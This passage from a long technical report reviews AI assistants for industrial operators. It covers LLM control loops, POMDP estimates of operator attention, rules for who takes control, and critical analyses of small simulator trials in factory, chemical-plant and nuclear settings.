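5. A reprompting agent uses that report to write a new request for the action agent, and the cycle repeats.

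If no acceptable response emerges within a fixed number of attempts, a conservative backup policy or a human operator takes over.

In the first test, the models had to find a route from a faulty state to normal operation on a map of permitted steps. The maps had 4 to 25 states, with 20 random maps of each size. OpenAI's GPT-4o found a valid route at the first attempt in 80% to 100% of cases, depending on map size, and solved the rest within five corrections. The small open model Llama 3.2 did much worse. On the largest maps, its success rate was 25% at first and only 30% after the corrections, and it often repeated routes that it had just been told to avoid. The correction loop therefore worked well for fixing a capable model's occasional mistakes but did little to help a weak model.

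The task was easy for conventional software because a standard search algorithm always finds the shortest route when it has a complete map. A real fault is harder because nobody has a complete map of it, and the experiment did not test that situation.

In the second test, the models had to keep the average temperature of two small heaters on target while a fan cooled one of them. Vyas and Mercangöz compared them with PID control, the standard algorithm in industrial control loops. In simulation, the average error was 0.21 degrees with PID and 0.62 with GPT-3.5, nearly three times as much. On the physical heaters, it was 0.76 degrees with PID and 1.03 with GPT-3.5. The paper's abstract describes the performance as "similar", which is wrong for the simulation and generous even for the physical heaters.

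Speed was another problem. On the physical heaters, a decision took 34 seconds on average and up to 73. The temperatures kept changing in the meantime, so the models were correcting plans based on outdated readings. The simulation avoided this by pausing the process while the models worked, which a plant cannot do.

The models also made poor forecasts. In one comparison, a language model's prediction was 0.09 degrees too high after 3 seconds and 3.31 degrees too high after 30. Some of its calculations left out heat lost to the surroundings. A companion should therefore take its forecasts from a simulation and use the language model to explain them.

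These models are now several generations old, so current ones would probably make fewer such errors. The division of work is likely to stay valid longer than the test figures. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest starting with language models as advisers that recommend responses and flag unusual conditions, and leaving fast control loops to PID. No operators took part in their tests, so the results do not show whether such an adviser would help an operator. Few industrial systems of this kind have reached production, and production use alone would not prove that they help operators.

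### How companions fail

An operator may accept wrong advice because of automation bias. A validation step lets fewer wrong recommendations reach the operator. If 5% of recommendations are wrong and validation catches 80% of those, only 1% of all recommendations are both wrong and approved. But the operator may then trust approved advice more than it deserves. AEGIS's diagnosis screen showed the evidence for each suspected cause. Also showing the strongest evidence against the preferred cause would give the operator a better chance of catching the remaining 1%.

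That calculation assumes the validation has independent data. A companion at Milford Haven that relied on the false valve signal would have misdiagnosed the problem, tested its plan in a simulation with an open valve, and approved it. AEGIS's designers planned to compare readings from different sensors because fitting three sensors for every measurement was too expensive for most plants. At Milford Haven, the flow and level readings would have contradicted the valve signal.

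The companion can also miss problems, because it only combines what the local agents report. In the drilling example, it forecast the blocked track from the parts' bookings. If two of the parts had not yet made a booking, the forecast would have been too optimistic. The companion should show how old its data are and which agents have not reported, so that the operator can tell "no congestion expected" from "no data".

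Even a companion that is always right can add to the operator's workload. If it sends a message every two minutes and each takes 15 seconds to read and answer, the messages take an eighth of the operator's time. Bullemer and colleagues wanted both the operator and the companion to be able to set up alerts, because engineers cannot foresee every condition that will matter. An operator could ask for a warning if the queue at drill 2 exceeds two parts before 10:30, and the alert would then disappear. Such temporary alerts would replace some of the permanent alarms chosen years earlier. A plant could also count how many of the companion's messages lead to a different action and remove the kinds that almost never do.

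Operators who let the companion do all the diagnosis will get less practice diagnosing problems themselves. This is especially serious in Vyas and Mercangöz's framework, because a person may have to take over after the software has run out of attempts. By then the problem is hard, time has passed, and the operator may not have followed any of it. The companion should at least show the operator the plans it tried and the limit each one broke. It would be better to involve the operator after the first or second failure, while there is still time to think.

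The companion can also become unavailable without warning. Vyas and Mercangöz point out that models running on a cloud service can fail when the network does, and a plant upset may cause the network failure. A simpler local program that groups alarms and displays the stored procedures would keep the most basic help available. Operators would need regular drills with only that program, and some with no companion.

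## Estimating the operator's state and deciding who acts

A companion agent's advice is little use if the operator is exhausted, overloaded or absorbed in another fault. Some designers therefore include an estimate of the operator's condition in the control loop, which the software uses to decide whether to ask the operator, wait or act by itself. The estimate is based on indirect evidence, so the design must also allow for it being wrong.

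### What sensors and logs can reveal

The cheapest evidence of an operator's state is the control system's log, which already records alarms, acknowledgements, commands and the screens the operator opens. Eye trackers, wristbands and cameras can add more. Any signal that suggests a problem with the operator could also have a harmless cause.

| Signal | What researchers take it to indicate | What else could cause it |
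|---|---|---|
| Slow response or missed alarm | Inattention or overload | The operator is already dealing with the fault |
| Gaze fixed on one area | Attentional tunnelling, in which a person absorbed in one task misses changes elsewhere | The problem is in that area |
| Faster heartbeat with less variation between beats | High mental workload | Climbing stairs |
| Higher skin conductance | Stress | A hot room |
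| Slower, less steady movement | Fatigue | An awkward tool |

Workload classifiers can be much less accurate under realistic conditions than in laboratory tests. *POMDP-Based Adaptive Interaction* (Singh, Roy and Chanel, 2022) describes an earlier study in which 14 people flew a simulated aircraft while answering requests from drones. A classifier distinguished low workload from high with 75% accuracy when the researchers drew both training and test data from a mix of samples from all of a person's missions. When they trained it on the beginning of a session and tested it on the end, accuracy generally fell to chance, about 50%. The best realistic result was 59.8%, using heart signals and a classifier trained on other people.

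A plant would get many false readings from such a classifier. Suppose it is right 60% of the time for both overloaded and normal operators, and an operator is overloaded 10% of the time. A warning then raises the probability of overload only to:

0.1 × 0.6 / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4) ≈ 0.14

Six out of seven warnings would be false. Combining signals helps somewhat. Chanel and colleagues report 74% accuracy when using gaze, heartbeat, mouse clicks and keystrokes to predict whether a person would do well or badly in a robot game. The review *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026) gives the same figure for a system that used gaze and task behaviour to tell high from low situation awareness. At 74% accuracy, about three in four warnings in the example would still be false.

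Logs are less intrusive than sensors, and one study got better results from them. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues used logs to predict whether people running a simulated formaldehyde plant would fail a scenario. Their best model was 89.5% accurate and caught 77.8% of the failures. About 72% of the cases were successes, so always predicting success would have been about 72% accurate.

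Much of that improvement may come from predictors that measure the failure itself. The strongest predictor was the number of alarms over the whole scenario, and a plant that is getting out of control produces more alarms. In the hardest scenario, "response time" meant how long the participant had kept the reactor from overheating, which is close to the outcome the model was meant to predict. A live system would not have either measurement in time to help the operator.

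The study also shows that designers can easily misread behaviour. Reaction time, an obvious predictor to try, had no predictive value. The researchers suggested that opening many screens could indicate poor awareness, but in one of their models, people who opened more screens were less likely to fail, other things being equal.

Fatigue is easier to measure than mental workload. Pereira and colleagues describe a network of wearable sensors that predicted physical fatigue in 43 workers in a real factory, but models trained on one demographic group did much worse on others. They also cite a 2025 review that found no method that reliably measures mental workload across different workplaces.

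### A hidden state and a belief about it

Since the software cannot observe attention directly, it has to work with probabilities. The usual mathematical tool is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of repeated decisions in which part of the situation is hidden. It consists of:

- a set of states S, such as "attentive" and "inattentive"
- a set of actions A, such as handing over, sounding another alarm or starting an automatic response
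- a set of observations Ω, such as "acknowledged" and "not acknowledged"
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
- an observation function O(o, a, s′), the probability of observing o when action a has led to s′
- a reward function R(s, a), the gain or loss from taking action a in state s
- an initial belief b₀, a probability for each state at the start

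"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. "Belief" is a technical term for the current set of probabilities. After each action and observation, the software updates it by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = O(o, a, s′) × Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / p(o | a, b)

The sum over all states s gives the probability of s′ before the observation. O then weights that probability by how likely the observation would be if s′ were the true state. The denominator is the overall probability of the observation, and dividing by it makes the new beliefs add up to 1. A poor sensor does less damage because its readings barely change the belief, but only if the designer has not overestimated the sensor's accuracy.

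A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible belief. The best policy maximises the expected total reward, and its value V satisfies:

V(b) = max over a of [ r(b, a) + γ Σ p(o | a, b) V(b′) ]

Here r(b, a) is the immediate reward averaged over the belief, the sum runs over the possible observations, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The second term distinguishes a POMDP from a simple alarm threshold. It includes the value of the information an action produces, so asking the operator a question can be worthwhile even if the question doesn't affect the plant. Exact solutions are usually infeasible to compute, but approximate ones are practical for small models.

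### One missed alarm

All the figures in this example are illustrative. The software starts with a belief of 0.8 that the operator is attentive. An attentive operator acknowledges an alarm in time with probability 0.9, an inattentive one with probability 0.3. An alarm sounds and nobody acknowledges it. If the operator's state has not changed in the meantime:

- Attentive, but no acknowledgement: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08
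- Inattentive, and no acknowledgement: 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14

The new belief that the operator is attentive is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.14) ≈ 0.36. If an attentive operator handles the fault successfully with probability 0.95 and an inattentive one with probability 0.4, handing over now succeeds with probability:

0.36 × 0.95 + 0.64 × 0.4 ≈ 0.60

Before the missed alarm, the figure was 0.84.

The alternative is an automatic fallback that cuts the feed to the reactor. Suppose it fails 2% of the time and always costs €20,000 in lost production, while an unhandled fault costs €100,000. The fallback's expected cost is then €22,000. Handing control to the operator has an expected cost of €16,000 before the missed alarm and €40,000 after it, so the missed alarm makes the fallback the better choice. The two options have equal expected cost at a belief of about 0.69.

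As a third option, the software could sound a louder alarm, which in this example makes half of all inattentive operators attentive, and then decide who acts.

| Option after the missed alarm | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Hand over immediately | €40,000 |
| Start the fallback immediately | €22,000 |
| Sound a louder alarm, then hand over if the operator acknowledges it and start the fallback if not | About €15,200 |

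The louder alarm raises the belief to 0.68. The operator acknowledges it 71% of the time. An acknowledgement raises the belief to 0.87, and handing over then has an expected cost of about €12,400. Without an acknowledgement, the expected cost is €22,000. The average is 0.71 × €12,400 + 0.29 × €22,000, or about €15,200, so the extra alarm is worth sounding if the delay costs less than about €6,800.

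The weakest assumption is the 0.9 probability that an attentive operator acknowledges an alarm in time, because an operator who is busy fixing the fault may not stop to do so. If attentive operators acknowledged only 60% of alarms in time, as might happen in an alarm flood, the estimated probability that the operator is attentive would be 0.70 after a missed alarm, and handing over would be slightly better than the fallback. A system calibrated on quiet shifts could therefore switch to the fallback while the operator was handling the fault well.

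Several missed alarms make this worse. A second missed alarm would lower the belief from 0.36 to 0.08 if it were independent of the first. But ten alarms from one blocked valve are closer to one piece of evidence than ten, so the software should count them as a group.

### Operators who know they are being watched

Monitoring can also change the behaviour it measures. If the system reported missed alarms to a manager, operators would have a good reason to click to acknowledge every alarm immediately. If inattentive operators then acknowledged 80% of alarms in time instead of 30%, an acknowledgement would raise the estimated probability that the operator was attentive from 0.8 to only 0.82, so it would provide almost no evidence of attention.

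Pereira and colleagues warn that workers may distrust a system that uses their physiological data to change their tasks without explaining how, because they fear for their jobs and privacy. The data are sensitive biometric information, and automated worker monitoring can legally count as high-risk. The researchers want employers to consult workers before introducing such a system and to let them override a task change before it takes effect.

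A plant could reduce the risk by estimating the operator's state from the control log alone, deleting the estimates after the shift and keeping them out of performance reviews. These limits would leave engineers with less of the stored data they need to find out how often the estimates are wrong. Volunteers in a simulator could provide some of this data.

### Mixed-initiative systems tried with people

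In a mixed-initiative system, either the person or the machine can take over a task. The classical version assigns tasks by skill. Chanel and colleagues also consider current capability, because the person who is generally best at a task may be exhausted when it comes up.

A modest use for an estimate of the operator's state is deciding when to interrupt. *Considering Human's Non-Deterministic Behavior and his Availability State* tested this with ten people who helped autonomous vehicles identify targets in a search-and-rescue task while memorising digits. The system used an eye tracker to estimate whether the person was available. If the person seemed busy, a vehicle identified the target itself, with a greater risk of error. People did better at the memory task when the system took their availability into account, and the vehicles' mission went no worse. Chanel and colleagues acknowledge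 that they invented the accuracy figures for people and vehicles in their model.

Singh and colleagues went further and included workload itself in a POMDP. The model's 16 states combined four mission situations, two performance levels and two workload levels. Every six seconds, the software could withhold an image-identification request, a radio-channel request, both or neither. Thirteen people each flew one test mission with this adaptation and one without. With it, they reported less workload, frustration and effort, and flew significantly better.

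The result supports withholding work from busy people, but it is weak evidence that the software could tell who was busy. The software estimated workload using the classifier with 59.8% accuracy, and people are likely to feel less loaded whenever they get fewer tasks. A comparison mission that withheld the same number of requests at random would separate the effect of detecting workload from the effect of giving people fewer tasks. The model also assumed that workload stayed at one level for about five minutes because the experimenters had planned it that way, whereas workload in a plant upset is unplanned.

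A more ambitious system changes who is in control. *Offline Risk-sensitive RL with Partial Observability to Enhance Performance in Human-Robot Teaming* (Angelotti, Lounis and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to a game in which a person and a robot have ten minutes to put out fires among nine trees. The person also has to refill a water tank and mend its leaks. Software switches the robot between manual and automatic control and turns the alarms on or off.

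The researchers started with 72 missions by 18 people, in which these settings changed at random every ten seconds. They labelled every moment of the best quarter of missions as good performance and every moment of the worst quarter as bad, then trained classifiers to recognise the difference from behaviour, gaze and heartbeat. From this they built a POMDP whose hidden state was how well the team was performing. Because 72 missions leave a lot of uncertainty, they generated many plausible versions of the model and chose a policy that performed well across them.

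In a new experiment with 26 people, the chosen policy scored significantly higher than random switching. Random switching is a weak baseline, since no designer would choose it. The labels are also crude, because a mission labelled bad can contain several good minutes. The earlier missions are a better argument for adapting to the person, because they suggested that more automation could help low scorers and hinder high scorers. If so, a single fixed setting would be wrong for one of the two groups.

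### Predicting failure in a chemical control room

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, proposed a similar arrangement for chemical plants, using the same formaldehyde simulator as the later study of control logs. It works in four steps:

1. A dynamic influence diagram, a probabilistic model of the process and the available decisions over time, identifies the fault and selects the relevant part of the procedure.
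2. If the procedure calls for an exact setting, such as a flow of cooling water, a program trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error in the simulator) calculates it. The screen shows the number only if it lies within a range that the influence diagram considers acceptable. Otherwise the operator gets the range.
3. A hidden Markov model reads the process data, alarms and operator commands and predicts whether the operator is heading for failure.
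4. Depending on the prediction, the system suggests a manual adjustment or offers to make the adjustment itself.

A hidden Markov model is a POMDP without actions and rewards, so it tracks a hidden state but does not choose what to do about it. The researchers' model had three hidden states, one of which they identified with failure. They report that it predicted failure with 95.8% accuracy in the alarm-flood scenario, often well before the failure occurred.

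They fitted the model to logs after the experiment and never ran it live, and they report no test on people whose data had not been used to fit it. Failure was also common in that scenario. The later study estimated that people with on-screen procedures succeeded only about a third of the time, so always predicting failure would have been right in most cases.

The last step also has a logical problem, because the system takes over only after the operator confirms, even when it has just predicted that the operator will fail. An overloaded operator may not read the request, and one who has misunderstood the fault may refuse it. Confirmation is a sensible protection against false predictions, but the plant needs another protection for when the prediction is right and nobody answers.

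Later research has mostly improved the estimate of the operator's state. *Managing the unexpected* dropped the wearable sensors, and *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction* (2026) tracks the situation awareness of nuclear operators over time. The 2026 paper checks its estimates against subjective assessments, which is a weak test if those assessments are self-ratings like SART. Pereira and colleagues found no publicly documented and validated system that uses live sensing of workers to inform operational decisions and lets the workers respond to those decisions.

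### Who may overrule whom

In *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), the person can override the machine, but the machine can take over from the person only if both agree. The model compares the expected costs of human and automatic control, accounting for the cost of switching and the probability that the person will intervene. When the automation performs badly, a tired or trusting operator waits longer to step in than an alert one. Designers can influence the probability of intervention with alerts and a better distribution of work.

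Mutual agreement protects the operator's authority but fails if the operator has collapsed or left the room. Chanel and colleagues observe that people do not always accept a machine taking the initiative unless their own performance has deteriorated. That may also be when they are least able to judge their performance. A plant can list in advance a few protective actions, such as reducing the feed, that the software may take without permission. The operator could reverse them unless doing so would break a hard safety limit.

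Frequent switching would confuse operators even if every switch were correct. With a single threshold of 0.69, control would pass back and forth as the belief drifted between 0.68 and 0.70. To avoid this, the software could use two thresholds, taking over when the belief falls below 0.5 and offering control back when it rises above 0.8. The operator should have to accept control explicitly, because otherwise each side may act as if the other had it.

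The automation can also act during a handover, before the operator takes control. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes a ship that carries out a fallback manoeuvre between the alert and an onshore operator's override. Its study of what operators need during that interval covered only five sessions, so it is more a source of design ideas than a test of them. A factory could similarly hold parts upstream until someone accepts control.

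### Time limits, safe states, filters and a second person

Many plants could get much of the benefit without estimating anyone's mental state.

| Safeguard | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | Nobody acts, for whatever reason | A prompt but wrong action |
| Default safe state | Faults that stopping or slowing the process can contain | Processes that are dangerous to stop |
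| Command filter | A command that breaks a known rule | Inaction, and errors no rule covers |
| Second person | Errors that a fresh look reveals | Misunderstandings that both people share |

To set the operator's time limit, an engineer works backwards from when the accident would happen. If a reactor would reach a dangerous temperature 20 minutes after the alarm, cutting the feed takes 8 minutes to work, and the engineer allows a 5-minute margin, the operator has 7 minutes to act. The timer should stop only when someone takes effective action, not when someone acknowledges the alarm. An operator partway through a good repair could ask for one extension, as long as it fits within the margin.

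When the time runs out, the process needs a safe default state. For a tank heater, this is "off". In a connected plant, stopping one unit can overfill the tank before it and leave the unit after it without feed, so the safest state may be reduced flow. Some processes have no state that stays safe for long, so the default can only delay the danger.

A command filter checks every command from a person or an agent before it reaches the equipment. For example, it could refuse to open a vessel's inlet while the outlet is shut. UPHF lists a safety filter among its tools for handling incidents, along with model checking, which searches the possible states of a system model for rule violations. A filter needs reliable data, so the false valve signal at Milford Haven would have defeated this rule.

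Filters can also block an unusual command that is correct. A second person could be allowed to release the command, preferably someone at another desk who assesses the situation before hearing the operator's view. Judging independently makes them less likely to repeat any mistake the operator has made.

The costs from the missed-alarm example allow a rough comparison. Handing over immediately fails 40% of the time. Suppose that in three quarters of those failures the operator does nothing, and a time limit then starts the fallback while it can still work. The expected cost is:

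0.3 × €22,000 + 0.1 × €100,000 = €16,600

This is close to the €15,200 cost of the POMDP's best option, and the timer needs no data on the operator's attention. If a filter also stopped half of the wrong actions and the timer then started the fallback, the cost would fall to €12,700. These figures are invented, and a plant could combine the methods. But a timer and a filter are easier to test than an estimate of attention, and do not have to distinguish an inattentive operator from a busy one. The estimate is better suited to decisions where a mistake does little harm, such as whether to delay a routine message by two minutes.

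## Experiments with assistants in factories and control rooms

Researchers have tested assistants with people in simulations of a factory cell, a chemical plant and a nuclear plant. Several made people faster. The evidence that they prevented failures or improved situation awareness is much weaker, partly because the trials were small and few measured awareness well.

### A digital twin for the supervisor of a factory cell

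HUMANISM, a French research project, put a person in charge of the Valenciennes cell. The shuttles still find their own way using potential fields, the signals that draw them to available machines, while a supervisor watches output and energy use. *Designing human–system cooperation in industry 4.0 with cognitive work analysis* (Pacaux-Lemoine, Berdal and colleagues, 2021) tested whether an assistant helped 23 students do this job. A software emulator replaced the real cell, and two real mobile robots drove around a projection of the cell to deliver supplies and collect finished products.

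Each student had ten minutes to make 15 products of three types without exceeding an energy limit. The supervisor could change how strongly a production robot attracted shuttles, or send a shuttle to a particular robot. One operation took 20 seconds on either of two robots but used 475 units of energy on the first and 300 on the second. A third robot did it in 15 seconds using 450 units. A supervisor under a tight energy limit would want to weaken the first robot's attraction so that more shuttles went to the second.

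The researchers disturbed the run in three ways:

- After 3 minutes the energy limit began to fall, and within 45 seconds it was at 65% of its original value.
- After 5 minutes a production robot broke down for two minutes.
- After 8 minutes the energy limit rose again, to 80%.

All the students had a 30-minute presentation, 15 minutes of practice and a set of written procedures. About half also had an assistant with two tools. A digital twin simulated the next stretch of production from the current state of the cell, so the supervisor could try new field strengths and see the effect on energy use. A planning aid compared the work the queued products required with what the robots could do.

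Neither output nor energy use differed significantly between the two groups. With so few people, only a very large effect would have shown up. Judging by the spread of results in a follow-up study, the experiment would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect on output only if the assistant had added about two finished products to an average of roughly seven.

In their abstract, Pacaux-Lemoine and colleagues report that the assistant gave the students a correct awareness of the situation, kept their workload manageable and let them reach the expected production. The researchers asked the students to name the three most effective, most efficient and busiest robots, which would have been a fair test of awareness, but they report no scores. The production claim is also doubtful, since average output was about seven products, less than half the plan.

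Pacaux-Lemoine and colleagues did find a difference in how people loaded the cell. Without the assistant, 6 of 11 students started with two products of each type, compared with 2 of 12 with it. (These counts come from the published percentages, which fit all 23 students but not the 21 who supposedly remained after exclusions.) They conclude that the assistant seemed to diversify people's strategies. Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, gives a p-value of about 0.09, so the difference could well be chance. More varied strategies would also help only if some of them worked better.

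The students' written comments are more informative than the statistics. They said that redirecting shuttles and driving the mobile robots took so much attention that they had little time for the assistant. They also had to watch four screens. They wanted production robots to request supplies themselves and the assistant to give advice and alerts. A digital twin that only answers questions is of little use to operators who are too busy to ask them, and Pacaux-Lemoine and colleagues concluded that a future assistant should propose solutions.

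The digital twin's task was also unusually easy in this trial. The twin was a copy of the emulator and used the same algorithm as the shuttles, so it avoided the small delays that had made Zambrano Rey's forecasts for the real cell too optimistic. Supervisors of a real cell would need to learn both how to use the twin and how far to trust it.

### One supervisor or several

Another remedy for an overloaded operator is to share the work. *From Human-Human to Human-Machine Cooperation in Manufacturing 4.0* (Habib, Pacaux-Lemoine and colleagues, 2021) compared 20 students who ran the cell alone with 24 who shared the job. In the shared version, one person managed production, another managed the mobile robots, and a third evaluated their work in writing.

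The 20 students who worked alone almost certainly came from the earlier trial. Both samples began with 23 students aged 20 to 23, both included two women, and Habib and colleagues call their study a follow-up. The comparison is therefore probably between two successive experiments, and differences between the two groups could have affected the result.

Workload scores came from the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). People rate six sources of workload from 0 to 100, then compare them in pairs. Each source's weight, from 0 to 5, is the number of times they choose it as the more important of the two.

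| Average | Alone | Shared | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products finished | 6.80 | 7.04 | 0.273 |
| Energy used above the limit (kWh) | 624 | 418 | 0.106 |
| Overall workload (0–100) | 65.9 | 64.1 | 0.344 |
| Weighted time pressure (0–500) | 246.5 | 190.0 | 0.070 |
| Weighted physical demand (0–500) | 8.5 | 43.8 | 0.034 |
| Feeling of control over the shuttles (1–7) | 4.05 | 4.83 | 0.049 |

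Sharing the work did not significantly change output, energy use or overall workload. These comparisons may rest on less data than they appear to. Twenty-four people worked in eight teams of three, and each team produced one total per run, but Habib and colleagues analyse 24 results without explaining whether people swapped roles and repeated the run.

The greater feeling of control is also weak evidence. The p-value of 0.049 matches a one-sided test, which tests only for an improvement, and a two-sided test on the same averages gives about 0.10. The question about control was also one of 11 about cooperation. If sharing made no difference to any of them and the answers were independent, there would still be a 43% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05.

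Habib and colleagues report in their abstract that physical demand was lower when people shared the work, but their table shows that it was higher. The table is probably right, because its six weighted ratings add up to the overall workload scores and would not if the two physical-demand figures were swapped. The researchers suggest that talking and listening to a partner added to the effort. Both physical-demand figures are very low on a scale that goes up to 500, so the difference has little practical importance.

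The researchers also used a clustering program to group participants by score and use of the simulation tool. The high scorers used the tool about three times on average and the low scorers about once, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.126). Some participants had no access to the tool, so low use was not always a choice. The high scorers reported a much higher workload (71 versus 48), and more of them often played video games. Perhaps the tool helped but required extra effort, or perhaps keen gamers tried harder and explored more of the interface, but the data cannot separate these explanations.

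### Four levels of support in a chemical control room

The largest of these trials used a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, divided 92 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, into four groups of 23. Each group had more support than the one before:

1. Alarms without priorities and a booklet of procedures.
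2. Alarms coloured by priority, with the same booklet.
3. Coloured alarms and procedures on the screen.
4. Coloured alarms, on-screen procedures and an AI assistant.

The assistant was the one Abbas and colleagues describe, except that it did not predict operator failure. It could start advising before the first alarm. A button blinked whenever the advice changed, and the operator pressed it to acknowledge the new advice.

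Everyone worked through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes. In the first, the pressure control on a methanol tank failed, and the operator had to adjust the flow of nitrogen by hand. In the second, the nitrogen supply failed, and the operator had to switch to a slow backup and reduce the pump's power in the meantime. The third began with a cooling fault and turned into an alarm flood. Only a worker in the plant could repair the fault, so the operator had to keep the reactor from overheating until the 18th minute.

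*Managing the unexpected* reports results for 87 of the participants. In the first two scenarios, people with the assistant reacted faster, restored the pressure sooner and had fewer alarms than those with on-screen procedures alone. In the second scenario, they also set the pump more accurately, and their errors had milder consequences.

The assistant did not significantly reduce the number of people who failed in any scenario. Nearly everyone succeeded in the first scenario, which left almost no room for improvement. In the alarm flood, the only significant difference was that people with the assistant acknowledged more alarms, but acknowledging an alarm does not cool the reactor. They also kept the reactor under control for a somewhat shorter time, although this difference was not significant (p = 0.06).

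In the flood, significantly fewer people failed when the alarms were coloured by priority (p = 0.034), and those with coloured alarms held out longer before the temperature rose. The researchers describe this longer "response time" as a drawback, although longer was better in this scenario.

Across the scenarios, the researchers made 96 comparisons between neighbouring groups. If none of the support had any effect, about five would still reach significance by chance. The assistant's effect on reaction and recovery times would remain significant after a strict correction for this, because those p-values were below 0.0005, but the effect of coloured alarms on failures would not. The researchers also did not directly test the full set of support against the basic set-up, which is the comparison a plant manager would probably want first.

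The researchers also built two statistical models to estimate the chance of success. They disagree about which set-up was best in the alarm flood.

| Support | Success in the flood, Bayesian network | Success in the flood, regression |
|---|---|---|
| Uncoloured alarms, paper procedures | 22% | 31% |
| Coloured alarms, paper procedures | 52% | 38% |
| Coloured alarms, on-screen procedures | 36% | 43% |
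| The same, with the AI assistant | 31% | 45% |

The Bayesian network treats the four set-ups as separate categories, and in it coloured alarms with paper did best. The regression uses a single coefficient for the group number, as though the set-ups were equal steps on a scale from 1 to 4. Its estimates therefore tend to rise or fall steadily across the groups, so it could not easily show that support had helped up to a point and then stopped helping. This makes its ranking poor evidence that the assistant was the best option.

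The network's ranking is also uncertain. With 21 people in each of the last two groups, the gap between 36% and 31% is about one person. Paper procedures may have had an advantage because they are simple and familiar, as the researchers suggest, but the direct comparison of failures with paper and on-screen procedures found no significant difference (p = 0.555).

The assistant probably helped less in the alarm flood partly because it distracted operators when they were busiest. Its recommended settings changed with the state of the plant, and the button blinked again each time. During an alarm flood, an assistant might work better if it showed only the one action that protects the reactor.

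### Did the assistant make operators more aware?

Abbas and colleagues used the same simulator to compare 47 people with and without the assistant. This analysis is not an independent confirmation of the larger one. Its two set-ups match the last two of the four groups, and both papers refer readers to the same description of the data, published by Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Experiment data*. The participants must be largely or entirely the same people. (Abbas and colleagues give the group sizes as 23 and 25, which add up to 48.)

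With the assistant, people reported less workload and acted faster, but they left the plant in about the same state as without it. They scored lower on situation awareness, both on SART, which relies on self-ratings, and on a version of SPAM that averaged answers about monitoring, planning and intervening. Abbas and colleagues accept in their discussion that awareness was lower with the assistant, but they state in their abstract and conclusion that it was higher.

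The journal version, *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), repeats the contradiction. The abstract claims increased awareness, but the introduction warns of reduced awareness and excessive reliance on the system. Someone who read only the abstract would get the wrong result.

The lower awareness scores are plausible. Eye tracking showed that people with the assistant looked more at its suggestions and less at the full procedures. Someone who follows three suggested steps can restore the pressure quickly without working out why it fell. But Abbas and colleagues give no significance test for the difference in awareness, so it could be due to chance. They also averaged each person's results over all three scenarios, although the assistant helped in only two.

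The wristband data are mixed on whether the assistant made the work less stressful. People with the assistant had a slower pulse but higher skin conductance and temperature. Abbas and colleagues interpret the slower pulse as a possible sign of reduced stress, but higher skin conductance usually suggests more stress.

Within the group that had the assistant, people who found its advice easier to understand scored higher on the version of SPAM used to measure their awareness. Those who stayed closer to its recommended settings recovered faster. Better explanations may have improved awareness, or people who already understood the plant well may have found the explanations easier to follow. To find out, researchers would have to vary the amount of explanation between people.

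The larger dataset has a similar difficulty. In *Managing the unexpected*, a high SART score strongly predicted success, while the version of SPAM dropped out of the model. Participants answered the questionnaires after each scenario, when many of them would have known how it had ended, and those who had just watched the reactor overheat were unlikely to rate their own understanding highly.

### Choosing a procedure in a nuclear plant

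A 2012 nuclear trial had clearer results, perhaps because the task was narrower. According to Abbas and colleagues' summary, Hsieh and others tested software that helps operators identify which procedure to use in an abnormal situation. The participants were 32 graduate students with backgrounds similar to those of new nuclear operators, and they had to pass a qualification test first.

With the software, errors and decision time each fell by 25% and accuracy rose by 18%. The students also reported less mental workload and preferred working with it. This is good evidence that software can help inexperienced people find the right procedure. However, handling an upset takes more than finding a procedure, and the chemical trial showed that people with good instructions can still lose control of a reactor.

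Abbas and colleagues also describe a support system for the first stage of a nuclear emergency that removed 95% of the operator's tasks in scenario tests. That figure does not measure how well anyone performed. If the remaining 5% includes the hardest decision, the operator may be no more likely to get it right, and will have done less beforehand to prepare for it.

### Comparing the trials

| Trial | People | What differed | Performance | Evidence on awareness |
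|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacaux-Lemoine and colleagues, factory cell | 23 students | Digital twin and planning aid, or neither | No significant difference in output or energy use | Claimed, but no scores given |
| Habib and colleagues, factory cell | 44 students analysed | One person or shared tasks | No significant difference | Not measured; feeling of control rose slightly |
| *Managing the unexpected*, chemical plant | 87 analysed, mostly students | Four levels of support | AI faster in two scenarios; no significant effect on failures | Self-ratings predicted success |
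| Abbas and colleagues, chemical plant | 47, largely or entirely from the same sample | On-screen procedures with or without AI | Faster with AI; final state of the plant about the same | Lower scores with AI, without a significance test |
| Hsieh and others, nuclear plant | 32 graduate students | With or without help choosing a procedure | Fewer errors and faster decisions | None in the summary |

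Nobody knows how well these results would apply to professional operators. Students may gain more from an assistant because they have more to learn from it, and an expert who recognises a fault at once may find the same advice distracting. But professionals could also gain more than students. After 15 minutes of practice, a student is still learning where the buttons are and may have no attention left for a digital twin that a trained operator could use easily. The licensed nuclear crews in Jamieson and Skraaning's experiment performed about equally well at every degree of automation, which suggests that training can reduce the effect of design differences in either direction.

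Researchers could study the effect of practice fairly cheaply. After one run, some students in the factory trial said that next time they would spend more time planning before starting production. A new trial could have each person complete five runs and compare the assistant's effect in the first and the fifth. An assistant that helps only in the first run belongs in training. If it helps only in the fifth, the published trials were too short to show its value.

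Most of the known harms of automation also don't show up in short sessions. A supervisor is unlikely to lose concentration in ten minutes, and losing the skill to diagnose faults takes far longer. Every participant knew that something was about to go wrong, which operators on a real night shift rarely know. An assistant that looks harmless in these trials could still leave operators out of practice after a year.

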